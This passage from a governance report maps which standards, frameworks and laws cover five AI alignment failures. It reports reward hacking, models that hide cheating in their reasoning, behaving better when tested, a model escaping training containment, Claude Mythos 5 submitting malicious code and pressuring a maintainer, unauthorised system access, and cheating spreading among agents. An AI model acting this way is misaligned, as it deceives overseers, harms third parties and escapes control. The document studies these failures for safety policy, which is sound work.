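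| EU code of practice | Systemic, with no such figure | CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the company identifies |

Because the code names manipulation as a risk, the AI Office could take responsibility for it and ask OpenAI for something firmer than an exploratory approach. SB 53 gives no California authority a comparable role unless the manipulation leads to one of the listed incidents.

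The duty to look for other risks could be the most important part of the code, because it addresses the weakness SaferAI found in all twelve frameworks. But it may achieve little if companies treat it as a formality. OpenAI's document for the EU and California describes structured processes for identifying risks, but these produced only the code's four categories.

California can also fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Fines make written commitments more credible, but they also give companies a reason to make fewer commitments wherever the law leaves a choice.

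### Does a commitment need a measure?

OpenAI's measurability criterion and Cohere's explanation both suggest an argument for selecting risks narrowly. A company needs a threshold to know when to act on a commitment, and a measure to tell whether a model has crossed that threshold. Risks that cannot be measured therefore cannot trigger commitments, and including them would fill the framework with promises that nobody can check.

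The argument has some support, since OpenAI's response to Astra was specific and costly, and the framework had described the relevant capability more than a year earlier. But Stelling and colleagues found many phrases in the frameworks, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", that make it hard to predict what a company will do.

The first premise is true only of conditional commitments. A company can also promise to do something at regular intervals or before every release. Anthropic has to publish its Risk Reports on schedule even if no model has crossed a new threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Neither duty depends on a test score. But an unconditional duty takes about as much work for a harmless model as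 for a dangerous one, so companies will be reluctant to make it demanding.

The second premise is too strong if "measure" means a test of the model, because a company can use forecasts and judgment to decide that a threshold has been met. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. A day before the disclosure, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

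A company can also base a threshold on something easier to observe than the danger itself. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how much people rely on a system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. A company can check both without knowing the model's goals. When a test is inconclusive, a company can assume the worse result. OpenAI has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

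However, thresholds based on judgment are easier for companies to interpret in their own favor. A company eager to release a model may decide that worrying evidence is inconclusive, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise, so a reliable test is better where one exists. But tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If companies strictly limited their frameworks to risks they could reliably test for, they would have to drop a risk as models got better at defeating its tests.

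In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling this out had become harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of this doubt, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its more capable models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes the same approach to misalignment. It breaks its argument into separate claims, including that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely and that the company has considered enough ways harm could occur. These judgments could be wrong, but a critic can see which claim to challenge. A company could assess persuasion or autonomous replication in the same way, without waiting for an agreed score.

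The argument's conclusion does not follow, because a risk too poorly understood to justify a pause can still trigger a duty to investigate. The trigger could be a plausible account of severe harm, and both nuclear weapons and autonomous replication would qualify. OpenAI's research categories come close to this, but a company can study a risk indefinitely. A stronger duty would set a deadline and specify what the company must assume if it misses it. For example, OpenAI could promise to treat its next model as capable of autonomous replication if it had no adequate test for that ability within a year. It already lists a similar response to sandbagging, which is to either find a way around it or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

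Even investigating a danger takes staff and computing power, and a company that investigated every plausible danger might neglect the worst ones. Companies therefore have to choose which dangers to investigate. Severity is a better basis for that choice than measurability, because it concerns how much people stand to lose. Measurability depends partly on which research companies have chosen to fund, so a company can keep a risk out of its framework by spending nothing on measuring it.

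## Alignment failures tested against the boundaries

A company that chose its risks by severity would still miss many alignment failures, because they tend to start small, as when an AI system closes a complaint without reading it or uses a trick to pass a test. These failures also fit poorly into documents that sort hazards by cause, because they involve no broken component or attacker. Usually, someone is responsible for such a failure only if a broader duty covers it.

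Each of the five failures below counts as owned if a body outside the company meets all three conditions of the ownership test. It counts as partly owned if such a body exists only in some settings, or if the company itself is the only owner. Otherwise it counts as unowned.

### A badly specified objective

The boiler manufacturer's assistant closed carbon monoxide reports unread because its training score rewarded closed cases. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where an AI system earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in how people grade its work. Vaid (2026) measured this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* by giving AI agents programming problems in which one automated test was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get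 past the test, but 7% of the agents working alone did so.

Several documents cover failures like this without naming them. ISO 21448 arguably treats a bad objective as an incomplete specification, and ED-324 leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European risk management standard, prEN 18228, requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when identifying its risks. That step would be a natural place to ask what the training rewarded, although a provider could describe the system's autonomy at length without mentioning the reward.

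Regulators' authority depends on the product. Aircraft and, in the EU, cars need approval, and from December 2027 national authorities will be able to ask about high-risk uses such as hiring. The boiler assistant is not high-risk, and neither are most coding agents. For coding agents, Nannini and colleagues list mainly transparency duties, plus product-security rules if the agents' code is used in a connected product. Company frameworks would seldom cover either case, because the harm is too small.

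The manufacturer could be liable if a customer died, which gives it a reason to be careful. But a court acts after the injury, and until then nobody has to ask which score the company used in training. The risk of a badly specified objective is therefore only partly owned. An authority can demand evidence for aircraft and cars, but not for most office software.

Punishing cheating can also make it harder to detect. Vaid describes earlier research in which developers monitored models' written reasoning for signs of cheating and based part of the training reward on the result. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

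### Better behaviour in tests than in use

A model may also behave well mainly when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, 1,000 tests will reveal about 5 cases of misbehaviour instead of 50, and running more tests of the same kind will not correct the underestimate.

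The published scopes of the car, aviation and European standards do not mention models that behave differently in tests than in use. Aviation avoids much of this problem by accident, since a frozen model that outlines runways has little opportunity to behave differently in a certification test than during a landing. For cars, ISO 21448 requires monitoring on the road, which gives evidence from real use.

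Among the companies that build general-purpose models, OpenAI lists sandbagging as one of its research categories. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, may be more common than the company believes.

Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely:

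- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment
- an analysis of how it trained the current models
- its alignment assessment of those models

Evaluation awareness most directly weakens the last of these, so it does not defeat the whole argument. But some of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models also comes from tests.

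METR, an independent evaluator of frontier AI risks, has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning more than once. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It worried that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

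In the later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would think.

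The review was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

Both reviews relied partly on grounds other than tests, namely a record of safe public use and limited ability. No such record exists before a release, and limited ability is a poor long-term safeguard when AI abilities grow every few months. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. For instance, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. An authority that demanded better evidence now would therefore have trouble specifying what it wanted.

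METR can publish criticism but cannot stop a release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Since then, METR has gained better access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold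 for automated research. METR's public disagreement answers some of Gyges's doubts about independence, but not the objection about authority.

This failure is better classed as partly owned than as unowned, because Anthropic accepts responsibility for it, can hold back a model and pays attention to outside reviewers. A stricter reader would call it unowned, since nobody can yet produce evidence that settles the question. But the ownership test does not require an owner to do the job well, which is also why the verdict gives little reassurance.

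### Misconduct in training, testing and internal use

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed.

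OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's new precautions. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Its strongest models continually test the containment. This is useful but slightly circular, because a misaligned model might not report every gap it finds.

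The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had its own incident in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

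In the most serious run, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and tried to pressure the maintainer, who had no part in the test, into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5. If Anthropic's count and AISI's cover the same challenge, only one of the 79 runs with other models included unsanctioned actions.

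Anthropic also found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four occurred in evaluations built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case, which the company found while preparing transcripts that METR had requested. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

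It is disputed whether these were security or alignment failures. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted earlier as thezvi, describes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed such incidents to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that explanation. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

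The classification affects who has to act. If the cause was a badly configured environment, the security team can fix the connection and close the case. If the model was also at fault, somebody has to examine how the company trained it, and the same fault could appear in a customer's office where the internet connection is intentional.

AISI's later investigation supports treating the model as part of the problem. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced behaviour in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators count misconduct as evidence even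 when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

Newer Claude models attacked less in these replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from evaluation awareness. This investigation of misconduct in a test therefore had the problem described earlier, that models may behave better because they recognise the test.

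Most of the standards do not apply this early in a model's life. The car standards cover series production, aviation authorities focus on the finished model, and the AI Act excludes most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Company frameworks apply earlier. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, applies during development, and a committee of the company's board oversees its leadership's decisions. California's SB 53 also covers internal use.

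Anthropic's Risk Report considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from use inside the company. Rules on internal use therefore matter a great deal. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework by saying that the company needs flexibility. That may be true, but flexibility also lets the company decide case by case how much evidence to demand of itself.

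Some AI companies already agree to outside scrutiny. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents working inside the companies.

Responsibility for a model's misconduct before release is partly assigned. OpenAI showed that a company can stop its most valuable work for eleven days, but it needed no outside approval to restart. In the tests, responsibility was also divided among the model's developer, the evaluator and sometimes the partner who built the environment. The software maintainer had no contract with any of them.

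### Failures among several agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams, and a team can fail even if each agent does well alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A single agent did everything in some runs, while in others a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model.

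The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could meet both. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, which brings the average to $1,445. The agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget, and a missed case was fatal according to the instructions.

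Teams generally chose worse than single agents. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, a difference of about 16 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the gaps for the other models were between 12 and 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to what a team will do.

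Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own module. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

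The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with power to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This is close to appointing a risk owner. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Interfaces between AI agents seem to end up without an owner, much as interfaces between companies do, though the study tested only Anthropic's models, on tasks built around a conflict between goals.

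Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether misconduct spreads, using the programming problems with a faulty test. Agents could see a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

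Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall share of cheaters after three more rounds from 30% to 12%.

Group influence explains only part of this cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. The spread also varied by model and task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most experiments began with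 a planted cheat, so they show how far a cheat can spread but provide little evidence of how often one would start in a real company.

A group of AI agents can get poor results even when no agent misbehaves. Paliskara and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different user and compete for shared resources. In four simulated settings, the group got worse results than a single agent coordinating everything. Each agent may be completely loyal to its own user, so testing agents for loyalty would not reveal the problem.

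*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an even simpler case. Groups of nine agents chose where to send their requests, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all agents received the same number in their instructions and 7.25 when each received a different number. The total number of requests for the main resource hardly changed, from 160 of 216 to 158. The choices were spread differently across the groups, and adding up the agents' individual answers could not have shown this.

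None of the standards or frameworks described so far takes a group of independently operated agents as its unit of analysis. According to Nannini and colleagues, neither the AI Act nor the draft European standards use "agent" as a category. They cite a report in which the think tank The Future Society expected the standards not to fully address risks from agents. The Commission's draft guidelines come closest, because they would have linked agents assessed as a whole when someone divides a high-risk task among them. That would not cover a coding team, or several users' assistants competing for the same computers.

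The failure is arguably partly owned when one company runs the whole team of agents. The AI Act's broad definition of an AI system could cover the team as a single system, and an aviation authority can examine all the components of an aircraft together. The company could also appoint a safety lead immediately. But when the agents belong to different companies, the failure is unowned, because nobody is responsible for the group and no one can stop all of its members or demand their combined records.

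### Gradual loss of human control

Suppose a water company lets an AI system schedule pump maintenance. Three months later, the company also has it handle chemical dosing within narrow limits, then purchasing, then night-time alarms. Each new task gets a risk assessment and an override button. After five years, the system handles 20 tasks and the last engineer who could run the works by hand has retired, so staff can still override the system but no longer know what to do afterwards.

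No single decision in this example was reckless, and there may never be an accident. The AI Act's human oversight requirement would apply to the dosing system if it counts as a safety component of the water supply, but probably not to purchasing. Either way, the requirement covers one system at a time. EASA's three levels of authority have the same limitation, because they grade a single application rather than everything an operator has delegated.

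Company frameworks are a worse fit for a slow transfer of control. OpenAI requires harm to be immediate or irremediable, and a slow transfer does not meet that criterion until it has gone very far. SB 53 requires a single incident, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports the same condition in OpenAI's second framework. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a knowledge-graph summary of METR's pilot, says the pilot also excluded indirect undermining of human control. That exclusion is understandable for a pilot that examined four companies over a month.

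The same process may be under way inside AI companies. Calvin complains, in a list Mowshowitz reproduces, that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Amodei regards this as ordinary business. It may well be, and the figure alone does not show that people have lost control of anything. But Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on the speed of progress, so a rising share of work that people no longer supervise closely would not necessarily cross it.

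The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) at least covers both sides of the problem, discussing loss of control as a malfunction and, in a separate chapter, risks to human autonomy as a systemic effect. Gradual delegation of the kind seen at the water company belongs partly to each category but could be missed under both, because nothing there has malfunctioned and one waterworks may seem too small to matter to society as a whole.

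On balance, nobody owns the risk of gradual loss of control, although parts of it would be fairly easy to assign. The EU's code of practice offers the best argument that someone does own it, because the AI Office can ask companies about loss of control and other risks to society. However, the code applies to the companies that provide models, and they cannot see what each water company has delegated to AI. A water regulator could own its share of the risk by requiring staff to practise running the works without AI every year, and by ordering changes if they failed. Other regulators could do the same for hospitals or banks. Nobody would own the combined effect, including the possibility that all these organisations come to depend on the same model.

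Counting the documents that mention a risk would not settle such questions. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose models and mainly address narrower systems. They cite two earlier studies that looked for gaps by comparing frontier AI practice with mature standards in healthcare and other sectors, but their own review does not count how many documents cover each risk. SaferAI found that one company in twelve covered all four areas SaferAI had chosen, but this figure measures coverage only in company frameworks. Even a complete count would show only which risks people had written down. The water company's risk could appear in every document without anyone having the power to order the yearly exercise.

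The table lists the AI Act's high-risk rules under "ISO/IEC and European" and groups SB 53 and the EU code with the company frameworks they regulate.

| Failure | Automotive | Aviation | ISO/IEC and European | Company frameworks and their laws | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly specified objective | Arguably within ISO 21448; owned where cars need approval | Owned through prior approval; ED-324 defers reinforcement learning | High-risk uses only, from December 2027 | Covered only if the harm could be very severe | Partly owned |
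| Better behaviour in tests than in use | Not named; road monitoring gives some evidence | Not named; current limits on AI leave little room for it | Not named in published scopes | Named by Anthropic and OpenAI, without a settled method | Partly owned; unowned on a stricter reading |
| Misconduct in training, testing or internal use | Outside standards for series production | Focus on the finished model | Mostly excluded before a product reaches the market | Companies can halt work; outside checks are mostly voluntary | Partly owned |
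| Failures among several agents | Covered from the side of one car | Components of one aircraft examined together | Draft guidelines cover linked agents in high-risk tasks | No framework takes the group as its unit | Unowned across companies; arguably partly owned within one |
| Gradual loss of human control | Not covered | Authority graded one application at a time | Oversight required one high-risk system at a time | EU code names loss of control; SB 53 needs a single incident | Unowned, though sector regulators could own parts |

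## Whether narrow scope does harm, and how excluded risks get owners

None of the five alignment failures has a full owner. That does not prove the standards' boundaries are wrong. Companies might have ignored a broader standard, and a narrow one does little damage if somebody else deals with the risks it excludes.

### The case against narrow scope

The argument has three premises:

1. People read a certificate as covering more than it does.
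2. Companies do what the certificate requires and little beyond it.
3. No other body takes up what the standard excludes.

If all three are true, a narrow standard raises risk by making people less watchful about a risk that nobody is reducing.

The Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) scandal supports the first premise. The French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone until inspectors caught it in 2010. The implants carried the European CE mark, and the German certification body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law gave such bodies no general duty to examine the implants themselves or the manufacturer's business records, unless something suggested that the devices might not comply. Few patients probably knew that the CE mark involved so little checking of the gel.

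Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, expects similar misunderstandings with AI, where customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out. Still, the PIP case suggests the worry is realistic, at least for people who, like the retailer's job applicants, never see a certificate's scope.

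### Do companies stop at what the certificate covers?

Researchers call it "symbolic adoption" when a company obtains a certificate without changing how it works. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed companies in China with ISO 9000 certificates. How seriously a company applied the standard depended on what its customers wanted, how closely they monitored it and whether it expected sanctions. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety programme. They found no sign that members improved faster than other chemical companies.

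This research is often discouraging, but it only weakly supports the second premise, because it describes companies neglecting things their programme did cover. A wider scope would have added more things for them to neglect, so the findings support enforcement more than expansion.

ISO 9001 allows a more direct test, because it is a quality standard with no requirements on worker safety. If certification drew managers' attention away from everything else, injuries should rise after a company adopts it. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster in sales, jobs and pay. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, although their total injury costs did not.

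The excluded subject therefore got no worse, and possibly a little better. The reason offered in *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* (2017) is that a programme aimed at a company's internal practices can have effects well beyond its stated goals. For example, a factory that records every defective part may discover which machine keeps jamming, and workers risk injury when they reach into that machine.

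But injuries in California already had owners. The state has a workplace safety agency, and many employers pay more for workers' compensation insurance if their staff get hurt. The result suggests that a narrow standard does no obvious harm where other bodies manage the excluded risk. We can infer little from it about AI risks that no such body manages.

Standards also seem to achieve more when they cover a subject directly than when they rely on side effects. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) estimated that certification to OHSAS 18001, a worker safety standard, reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the comparison is rough.

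The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, so it has to be made separately for each risk. The premise is false for a new aircraft design, because an authority can withhold approval whatever the standard excludes, but it is true when several companies' agents compete for the same computers.

The conclusion also depends on what would exist without the narrow standard. If there would be no standard, the narrow one makes people worse off only if it leads someone to drop a precaution or buy something they would have avoided. This arguably happened to PIP's patients, since the company could not have sold the implants in Europe without the CE mark.

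### The case for narrow scope

Defenders of narrow scope say that a broad standard becomes vague, slow and impossible to check. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, fits that description. It covers human rights, labour practices, the environment and four other subjects. Experts from about 99 countries worked on it for five years, and ISO published it in 2010 as guidance only. ISO states in the text that the standard is not suitable for certification, so auditors cannot fail a company for not meeting it.

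The interviews by Roberts and Ziosi help explain the delays. An ISO standard normally takes 18 to 36 months, and one expert thought a newcomer needed more than 18 months just to feel comfortable in the process. Some interviewees said that wider participation had slowed the work further, because people who joined late reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. A broader subject gives more groups a reason to attend, which brings in more newcomers.

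However, a narrow scope does not guarantee that a standard is finished quickly. ED-324 covers only a narrow class of models and is still a draft after seven years. UL 4600, the American standard for driverless vehicles, is far broader, yet UL published the first edition in April 2020 and the third in March 2023. Although broad standards are often vague, UL 4600 specifies what a company must argue and support with evidence, so an assessor can check the company's work against it.

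The other defence of narrow scope is that a clear exclusion shows where work remains. ISO 26262 is the best example. Its first edition, in 2011, excluded nominal performance, and ISO 21448 later filled much of that gap. The provisional version appeared after eight years and the full standard after eleven. Elaine Herzberg died in Tempe before either was published. People from the subcommittee that had made the exclusion wrote ISO 21448.

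Outsiders respond to exclusions less reliably. ISO 21448, for instance, excludes "feature abuse", and that risk still has no named owner. A clear exclusion can help someone who already has a mandate find the next problem to work on, but it does not give anyone that mandate.

A committee can therefore have good reasons to keep its scope narrow, provided that someone else is required to handle the risks it excludes. Several arrangements can assign that responsibility, and some are more binding than others.

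### General duties

In 1972, a committee chaired by Lord Robens reported that British safety law had become a patchwork of detailed rules for particular workplaces. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 added general duties to these rules. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees, and section 3 requires them to protect other people whom their business may affect, in both cases so far as is reasonably practicable. Neither section lists hazards, so the general duties still cover dangers that the detailed regulations omit.

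The duty applies before anyone gets hurt. The Science Museum in London faced prosecution under section 3 after inspectors found legionella, bacteria that can cause severe pneumonia, in its cooling system. The museum argued that the prosecution had to prove the bacteria had reached the public. In 1993, the Court of Appeal disagreed and held that a possibility of danger was enough.

Section 3 arguably covers the boiler manufacturer's assistant, which the EU AI Act barely touches. In court, the employer must prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable, and the usual test is whether the burden of taking it was grossly disproportionate to the risk. If the manufacturer receives 200 messages a year that mention carbon monoxide, and an employee needs five minutes to read and forward each one, the work takes less than 17 hours a year, which is hard to call disproportionate to a possible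 death.

A general duty is weak because it does not specify what anyone should do. An inspector who has never heard of reward hacking will not ask what score the assistant earned in training, and the employer may not think to ask either. The British duties also cover only health and safety, so they do not protect the women whom the retailer's hiring model rejects.

Wording can also narrow a general duty. The American equivalent, a 1970 law, requires employers to protect their own employees from "recognized hazards". That duty does not extend to the boiler company's customers, and it may not cover a new kind of AI failure that is not yet recognised. The EU code of practice is closer to the British approach because it requires companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names.

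### A safety case for the whole system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600 requires one that covers the entire automated vehicle over its whole life, along with maintenance, the engineers' software tools and the behaviour of other road users. The standard lists many things that developers tend to forget, and requires them to address the relevant ones or justify leaving them out. An independent assessor then reviews the case.

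If a scope clause does not mention roadside cameras, a carmaker can reasonably ignore them. Under UL 4600, that omission does not excuse the carmaker. If its cars rely on such a camera, it has to argue that they would not be dangerous if the camera missed a cyclist, even though another company trained the camera's model.

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, has built a safety case of this kind to support the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. It completed the case for its first driverless operations in Texas before they began in spring 2025. But Aurora itself decided that the case was complete. UL 4600 is voluntary and does not set an acceptable level of risk.

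A safety case can also cover everything and still be poor. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people involved had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. A company that has released many AI models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption.

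### Liability after harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for injury caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The main test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a company cannot meet it simply by pointing out that its technical standard excluded the danger.

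The directive also addresses how hard it is to prove a claim about a complicated model. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the claimant shows that this is likely.

Large liability awards give a manufacturer a reason to look for excluded risks, and its insurer a reason to ask about them. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over an April 2019 crash in which a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and a software company can replace its product many times in that period.

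Many harms never lead to a claim. If the driving policy cuts into a small gap and causes a collision two cars back, the injured driver may not know that an automated car was involved, and so may have nobody to sue. The directive compensates injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination by itself, so the rejected job applicants would need a different law.

Hidden alignment failures raise a further problem. A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. The developer of a model that behaved well in every available test would have an obvious reason to use the defence.

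### Lists of exclusions with a recipient and an expiry date

A standards body could publish a list of what each document excludes, who has agreed to take on each item, and when each exclusion ends. One entry for ISO/PAS 8800 might assign the development of AI outside the vehicle to TC 204, ISO's committee on intelligent transport systems, until the end of 2028. If TC 204 had produced nothing by then, carmakers would have to treat messages from such AI as unverified. This requirement matters most, because an expiry date achieves little without a consequence. It would have to go in the body of the standard, since a scope clause may not contain requirements.

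None of the AI standards described so far has a list like this, but EU law on hazardous substances in electronics has a similar one. The law restricts substances such as lead and lists exempted uses with expiry dates. A company that wants to keep an exemption has to apply for renewal at least 18 months before it expires and justify the request, so the work falls on the party that benefits from the exclusion.

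The weakness is that an exemption remains valid until the European Commission decides on the renewal, however long that takes. Several exemptions for lead were due to end in July 2021, but the Commission did not decide on them until 2025.

Aviation has a stricter rule for the software tools that engineers use in certification. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that a relevant change to an approved tool or its surroundings ends the approval by default, and the applicant must show which of the old evidence still holds. Zietsman wants documents that govern AI systems to state when they expire and who has to renew them. The proposal promotes Zietsman's own framework, but the aviation rule is still a useful precedent. If the same rule applied to exclusions, a committee would have to justify keeping one after a relevant change, such as a new kind of AI agent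 reaching the market.

A named recipient also has to agree to take on the risk. ISO can assign work to its own committees but not to a city, a ministry or an AI model company, so an entry that names one of them without its consent is only a recommendation.

### Liaison between committees

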